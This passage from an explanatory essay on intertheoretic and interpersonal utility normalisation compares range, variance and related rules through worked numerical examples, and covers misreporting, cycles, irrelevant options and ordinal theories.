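Armstrong also reported that Cotton-Barratt had found variance resistant to lying in some cases where the owner of one utility function doesn't know the others' utilities. An owner who does know them can still succeed by lying. If someone with u₁ reported 10, 10, 0 and 0 instead of 10, 9, 0 and 0, N₁ would rise only to 5, and B would win by 1.56 to 1.52.

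### Armstrong's case for range

Armstrong had worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, but he was less impressed by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he wrote that in a sense the work had failed, because no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. He found that range, which he called the dumbest normalisation, had the best formal properties. He had defined the tests in 2017, in *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, and a companion post gave these results:

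| Test | Range | Mean-max | Min-mean | Mean difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u and −u get the same scale | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Duplicate options make no difference | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Irrelevant observations make no difference (weak version) | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Irrelevant observations make no difference (strong version) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

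The negation test in the top row is the mirror-image test again, so both sides agree about it.

Adding a duplicate option can change the decision, even though it gives the decision-maker nothing new to choose. In the four-option example, mean-max picks C by 1.50 to 1.44. If we add an exact copy of A, the average of u₁ rises to 5.8 and the average of u₂ falls to 4.8. This changes N₁ to 4.2 and N₂ to 5.2, so B wins by 1.43 to 1.15. Variance normalisation also switches to B, by 1.46 to 1.41.

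MacAskill and colleagues answer that variance needs a measure, which assigns each option a share of the space of possibilities. An option and its copy then divide the share that the option had alone. If A and its copy get an eighth each and the other options keep a quarter each, the result is the same as it was without the copy. This also works for mean-max and mean difference, and Armstrong accepted in 2017 that the duplicate test matters less once there is a measure.

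However, someone has to choose the shares, and the copy mattered only because it raised A's share from a quarter to two-fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the person's fundamental prior, their credences before any evidence, so that the scale doesn't shift as they learn. Few people could say what theirs is. The measure removes the inconsistency, but in practice the user still faces much the same problem as defining a random policy.

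Armstrong worried more about information that is irrelevant to every utility function. Suppose an agent tosses a coin. After heads, it faces a choice worth 1 to u and nothing to v. After tails, it faces a choice worth 1 to v and nothing to u. If all policies count equally, u and v both have a standard deviation of 0.25.

Now suppose that after tails the agent first sees the light of a distant star, in one of 100 equally likely shades. The shade doesn't matter to either function, but a policy must now specify what to do for each one. Nearly all policies choose well for about half of the shades, so they score close to the average on v. The standard deviation of v falls to 0.025, so variance normalisation gives v ten times the weight of u. The range doesn't change, because the best policy still chooses well for every shade and the worst chooses badly for every shade. The average doesn't change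 either, so mean-max and min-mean are also unaffected.

In the 2017 post, variance passes the weak version of this test and fails the strong one. The weak version removes one of two equivalent observations and allows for cases where the agent could observe nothing else at that point. The standard deviation of every function then changes by the same factor, so their relative weights stay the same. The strong version adds another possible observation, and the factors can then differ between functions, as they do for u and v above. The 2018 post has only one test, whether a rule "combines indistinguishable choices". Variance fails it because it matches the strong version.

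This failure comes from calculating variance across whole policies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to calculate it separately for each decision the agent might face, then average the results, weighted by each decision's probability. One decision with a probability of ½ contributes as much as 100 identical decisions with a probability of 1/200 each, so the star makes no difference. Armstrong's example is therefore a good reason not to apply variance to policies, but it doesn't rule out variance altogether. A commenter on the 2017 post made the related complaint that Armstrong's axioms allow any relabelling of policies, although real policies have an internal structure of observations and responses that relabelling can destroy.

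### Options nobody would choose

All five rules in Armstrong's table violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on which others are available. He acknowledged this, but it weakens his case for range more than is apparent from the table. Suppose we add an option F to the four-option example, with −10 on u₁ and 0 on u₂. Both functions rank F below B, C and D, so nobody would choose it. Yet adding F doubles N₁ to 20, and range normalisation switches from B to C, which now scores 0.60 to B's 0.48.

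*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this objection to Kenneth Arrow, who noted in 1951 that scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 makes the result sensitive to adding or deleting dominated alternatives. One of Armstrong's commenters worried that someone could rig the result by listing impossible outcomes that one theory considers extremely good or bad. Armstrong replied to a similar criticism in 2018 that range uses the expected utility of policies, not the most extreme outcomes that could happen. That excludes impossible outcomes, but most agents can do something terrible, so they do have an option like F.

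Range also requires a best and a worst option. Total utilitarianism has neither if the population can always grow. Many unbounded theories still have a variance, provided that extreme values are rare enough, and MacAskill and colleagues count this in favour of variance. Another commenter on the 2018 post recommended variance because one can estimate it from a random sample, whereas searching every policy for the best and worst is often impossible. The estimate may be poor for a theory like Sophie's utilitarianism, because a sample would almost certainly miss the few extreme options that determine the variance.

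Variance and mean difference have a stronger case than range if someone can defend a measure over options. For a short list with no such measure, range at least keeps duplicates from changing the result, but its user should check whether anyone would take the list's extreme options seriously.

Economists have continued to develop the formal case for range, under the name relative utilitarianism. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives it from axioms, as Dhillon and Mertens (1999), Börgers and Choo (2017) and Marchant (2019) had done in related settings. At least one axiom in each derivation concerns how a group's preferences should change when its members' preferences change. These derivations don't contradict the theorems about variance, which start from equal influence instead.

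*Rational Bargaining* (2026) helps explain why irrelevant options are hard to ignore. It derives an asymmetric relative utilitarian solution from seven axioms, including a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives and a requirement that the result not depend on anyone's choice of units. If utilities were amounts of money that people would pay, their units would carry information, independence could hold in full, and the plain sum would be the natural measure. Armstrong's players pay in their own utility, which has no common unit, so each N has to come from the available options and can change when those options change.

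## Checking the result for known failures

Someone who draws up a new list of options for each decision also gets new units each time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call this narrow normalisation. They prove that it can lead someone round in a circle, using three theories and three options:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
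| R (credence 0.4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S (credence 0.3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T (credence 0.3) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, range, mean-max, variance and the other statistical rules all give the same result, because each makes the gap between the options equally large on every theory. The option with more credence behind it therefore wins. B beats A with 0.7 of the credence, since it is better on R and T. C beats B with 0.7, since it is better on R and S. But A beats C with 0.6, since it is better on S and T, so the winners form a loop. You can test for such loops by running the procedure on each pair of options.

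Broad normalisation sets the units once, for all the decisions the person might face. If A, B and C are the only options and count equally, the three theories already have the same spread, so their scores can stay as they are. The totals are 0.9 for A, 1.0 for B and 1.1 for C, whichever pair is on offer. Only the choice between A and C changes, because C is better than A by 2 on R, while A is better than C by only 1 on S and T, and narrow normalisation erased that difference.

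Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count the cycle as a reason to reject narrow normalisation, though not necessarily a decisive one. They put more weight on the fact that some decisions have higher stakes under one theory than under another. Lying might be a minor matter for a utilitarian and a grave one for a Kantian, but narrow normalisation gives both theories equal stakes in every decision.

The broad version relies on the fundamental prior over options, which few people could state. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that the narrow version would be easier to use, but reply that they are trying to say which choices are correct and that finding a usable procedure is a separate problem. Someone who needs a procedure could draw up one list of options for a family of related decisions, such as a year's donations, and use the resulting units throughout. That rules out cycles within the family,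 but not between families.

### Misreporting

In the four-option example, range normalisation picks B over C by 0.66 to 0.60. The owner of u₂ would rather have C, and can get it by reporting that B is worth 0 instead of 5. A is already worth 0 on u₂, so N₂ stays at 10. B's total falls to 0.36 and C wins. Any report below 4 is enough.

Armstrong acknowledged in a footnote to *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* that his method gives people a reason to lie, but he thought this was unavoidable in bargaining. In *Lying in negotiations*, he argues that if one party is honest and the other knows the honest party's utility function, the second party can lie to get any outcome that the rule would choose for some utility function. The liar just claims to have that function. The bargaining rule therefore only determines which outcomes the liar can choose from.

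Letting a random dictator decide is an exception, because a lie changes the outcome only when the liar is the dictator, and then the liar gets something they like less. Armstrong suspected that only variants of the random dictator are safe in this way, and they allow few gains from trade. In the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, he pointed out that using the random dictator only as a baseline doesn't give the same protection. Another commenter noted that someone might exploit the baseline by naming a false favourite that is slightly worse for themselves than their real one and ruinous for everyone else.

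For example, add an option G to the original four, worth 9.9 on u₁ and −100 on u₂. With honest reports, C still beats B by 1.50 to 1.35. If the owner of u₁ claims G is worth 10.1, the random dictator picks G 40% of the time. This lowers u₂'s baseline from 6 to −34 and raises N₂ from 4 to 44, so B beats C by about 0.66 to 0.14.

Armstrong suggested working out what the other party really values, perhaps by inspecting its code or history, and refusing to trade with parties that make this difficult. A party can also hide its own utility function, or bargain with many others at once, which makes it harder to invent a function that exploits them all. None of these measures completely removes the incentive to misrepresent one's values.

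Misreporting matters whenever whoever supplies the numbers has a stake in the result, even if the "players" are one person's moral theories, which can't lie themselves. An advocate of a theory might exaggerate how bad the alternatives are according to that theory, and someone whose preferences an AI is learning might answer strategically if they know how it will use the answers. People can also skew their own numbers when they already know which conclusion they want. Honest errors have the same effect as lies, so varying each number to find where the winner changes is a useful check. In the example, it changes when u₂'s score for B is 4, which is uncomfortably close to the 5 in the table.

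### Learning the size of the universe

Suppose the universe can hold either 1 or 999 units of value, with equal probability. A total utilitarian who controlled everything could expect to gain 500 units over a baseline of nothing, so N is 500. Then someone discovers the actual size. If N stays at 500, the total view has at most 1/500 = 0.002 at stake in a small universe and 999/500, or about 2, in a large one. A theory unaffected by the universe's size, such as egoism, has 1 at stake either way. If someone gives the two theories equal credence and both would use the same resources, almost everything goes to egoism in the small universe and to the total view in the large one.

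Wei Dai raised this problem with Armstrong in the comments on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* in September 2019. The lopsided result may not be a mistake, because, as Wei Dai had argued earlier, a real total utilitarian and a real egoist would both agree to such a deal in advance. The total utilitarian would give up money in the small universe, where it could do comparatively little good, for money in the large one. But Wei Dai still cared about the far future after learning that our universe could probably support only a finite amount of computation, and wondered whether a deal that nobody had made should change that.

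Armstrong's tentative answer was to normalise separately for each possible size. N is then 1 in the small universe and 999 in the large one, so the total view has 1 at stake in both. He saw that this distorts decisions made before the size is known, because averaging the rescaled utilities is different from rescaling the average. For example, one plan might secure all the value of a small universe and none of a large one, while another secures half the value of a large universe and none of a small one. If the two sizes are equally likely, the plans' expected values are 0.5 and 249.75 units. On the separate scales they are 0.5 and 0.25, so even someone certain of total utilitarianism would choose the first plan. Armstrong asked whether there was an obvious improvement and said he would think more about it.

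A decision-maker who expects to learn something important can check for this problem by working out each theory's stakes under every possible answer. If the stakes differ greatly, the decision-maker has to choose between keeping the original scale and rescaling, and both options have drawbacks.

### Desires that never come into play

In 2025, a forum user worried that normalisation puts people at a disadvantage for having desires that are irrelevant to the actual world. In the user's example, everyone wants food, but one person also badly wants a pet elephant. An elephant would require giving up too much food, so nobody gets one. The desire for an elephant still takes up part of that person's normalised utility, so their desire for food counts for less than everyone else's.

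The effect can be large. Suppose two people share 100 units of food, and each values x units at √x. The second person would also value an elephant at 20, but buying it would use up all the food. Under range normalisation, N is 10 for the first person and 20 for the second. Buying the elephant gives a total of 1, while the best division of the food gives 1.12, so they don't buy the elephant. But the best division gives the first person 80 units of food and the second only 20. If the second person hadn't wanted an elephant, each would have got 50.

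A random dictator baseline excluded options that no one would choose, but it doesn't help here, because this person would choose the elephant. The two values of N become 5 and 10, and the food is divided the same way.

The forum user considered counting only outcomes that might really happen, weighted by their probability, which removes the elephant from the calculation. However, a planner that already knows what it will do gives one outcome a probability of 1. Scaling everyone's utility to 1 at that outcome makes whatever the planner does look optimal.

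One can test for dilution by deleting an unfulfilled wish and checking whether anything else changes. Dilution wouldn't arise if the desires for food and for an elephant had separate weights, as partial preferences do in Armstrong's research agenda. But splitting desires up this way creates another problem.

### Comparisons nobody has made

Most partial preferences concern only a few outcomes, but utility functions can be added only if each assigns a number to every outcome. Armstrong shows what can go wrong in *Toy model piece #5*. In the example, a person prefers A to B, A to C, B to C, B to D and B to E, all equally strongly. Armstrong's previous method turned each preference into a function worth ½ at the better outcome, −½ at the worse one and 0 everywhere else, then added the functions.

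A and B both get a total of 1, although the person prefers A in the only direct comparison between them. B ties with A because it appears in more comparisons against inferior outcomes. If the person also preferred B to some further outcome F, B's total would exceed A's. The problem is that the zeros are meant to represent having no opinion about an outcome, but in the sum they work like a judgement that the outcome is middling. A simple test is whether the final utilities agree with each comparison the person made.

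Armstrong's replacement chooses the utilities whose gaps best fit the preferences. A preference with weight w has a target gap of w between its two outcomes. To score a proposed set of utilities, the method squares the difference between each target gap and the actual one, multiplies it by w, and adds up the results. The set with the smallest total is the best fit. With B fixed at 0, this gives A ⅔, C −⅔, and D and E −1 each. Adding F would put F at −1 and leave A above B. The gap between A and C is 4/3, a compromise between the direct preference's target of 1 and the gap of 2 implied by going through B.

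This method can't compare outcomes that no chain of preferences connects. If the person's only preferences were for A over C and B over D, nothing would determine how the first pair compares with the second. Armstrong gives each connected group of outcomes the same average utility. When a reader asked why, he said there was no information to distinguish the groups.

That convention can have strange results. A commenter on the same series imagined someone who prefers more social connection in worlds where everyone's basic needs are met, and prefers a good safety net in worlds where they live in extreme poverty. If nothing links these two preferences, the good worlds and the bad worlds have the same average utility, so poverty with a safety net ranks above comfort with little social connection. Asking the person for a comparison that links the two groups fixes this, but the comparison may be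 hard to make if they have never thought about it.

### Theories without the right numbers

Some moral theories may rank options without any fact about how much better one is than another. Such theories have no gap to measure, so N doesn't exist. Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, distinguishes this problem from the "easy" one of finding a common scale for theories that do have numbers.

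Before computing any N, one should check whether differences in each theory's scores mean anything. Theories that only rank options are one case where they may not. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* describes others, including theories on which some options have infinite value, theories with several dimensions of value where the first always takes priority, and theories that only divide options into permissible and impermissible. Common-sense morality may combine several structures, with precise comparisons between numbers of people helped, rough ones between works of art, and constraints whose weight is not a multiple of anything else's.

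MacAskill proposed supplying the missing numbers by giving each option in a ranking a Borda score, the number of options below it minus the number above it, and then normalising these scores by variance alongside the other theories. Tarsney objects that this invents information and makes the result depend on options nobody would choose. Suppose ten theories rank a million options and agree about which hundred are worth considering. Nine of them also rank the other 999,900 in detail, while the tenth treats those as equally bad. The tenth theory's scores then have a much smaller standard deviation, so after normalisation it counts about 58 times as much per unit of credence as each of the others.

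Tarsney writes that this would guarantee that the tenth theory's top-ranked option is chosen, even at a credence of 1%. That is too strong, since the other nine theories can outweigh the tenth if they agree. But the tenth would have more than a third of the total influence, merely because it doesn't distinguish between hopeless options. Tarsney thinks this objection has most force against narrow normalisation. For broad normalisation, the bigger worry is that a theory may have no well-defined variance.

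The opposite response is to discard whatever the theories don't share. One way is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. If only the best option on each function counts as permissible, this picks C in the four-option example, since C has a 0.6 probability of being permissible. This rule ignores that B is nearly the best option on u₁ and gets half the maximum score on u₂, which is the kind of information numerical utilities are meant to capture.

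Tarsney tentatively favours a third approach as the least bad of the three. It first combines theories with similar structures, using whatever rule suits them, and then combines the results. For example, someone could normalise and add the numbers from theories where they are meaningful, then use a voting rule to combine the resulting ranking with those of the theories that only rank. The second stage still has to invent or discard information, but the first uses the numbers where they exist.

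Carr doubts that anyone should take purely ordinal theories seriously. Such a theory could rank bombing a school below giving $5,000 or $4,999 to the Against Malaria Foundation, but on that theory it wouldn't be true that the bombing was much worse than the smaller donation. Carr finds this absurd and thinks a good theory would more likely have some numerical structure, though less than a full utility function.

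Carr therefore represents a theory by a set of functions that agree only on what the theory settles, much as we give Chile's latitude as a range because no single number would be right. This approach also covers purely ordinal theories, but their scores then have no upper or lower limits. That makes some decision rules unusable, and the rest generally forbid an option only if some alternative scores at least as well on every function and better on at least one. Carr replies that if this seems too permissive, either we have the wrong decision rule or the theory wasn't really ordinal.

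This suggests a check you can do by hand. Suppose u₂ in the four-option example gave only a ranking, with C first, then D, B and A. Under range normalisation, C would score 10 and A would score 0, but B could be anywhere in between. B wins overall if its u₂ score is above 4 and loses to C if it is below 4, so the ranking alone doesn't settle the choice. Knowing that B is at least halfway from A to C on u₂ would be enough to show that B wins.
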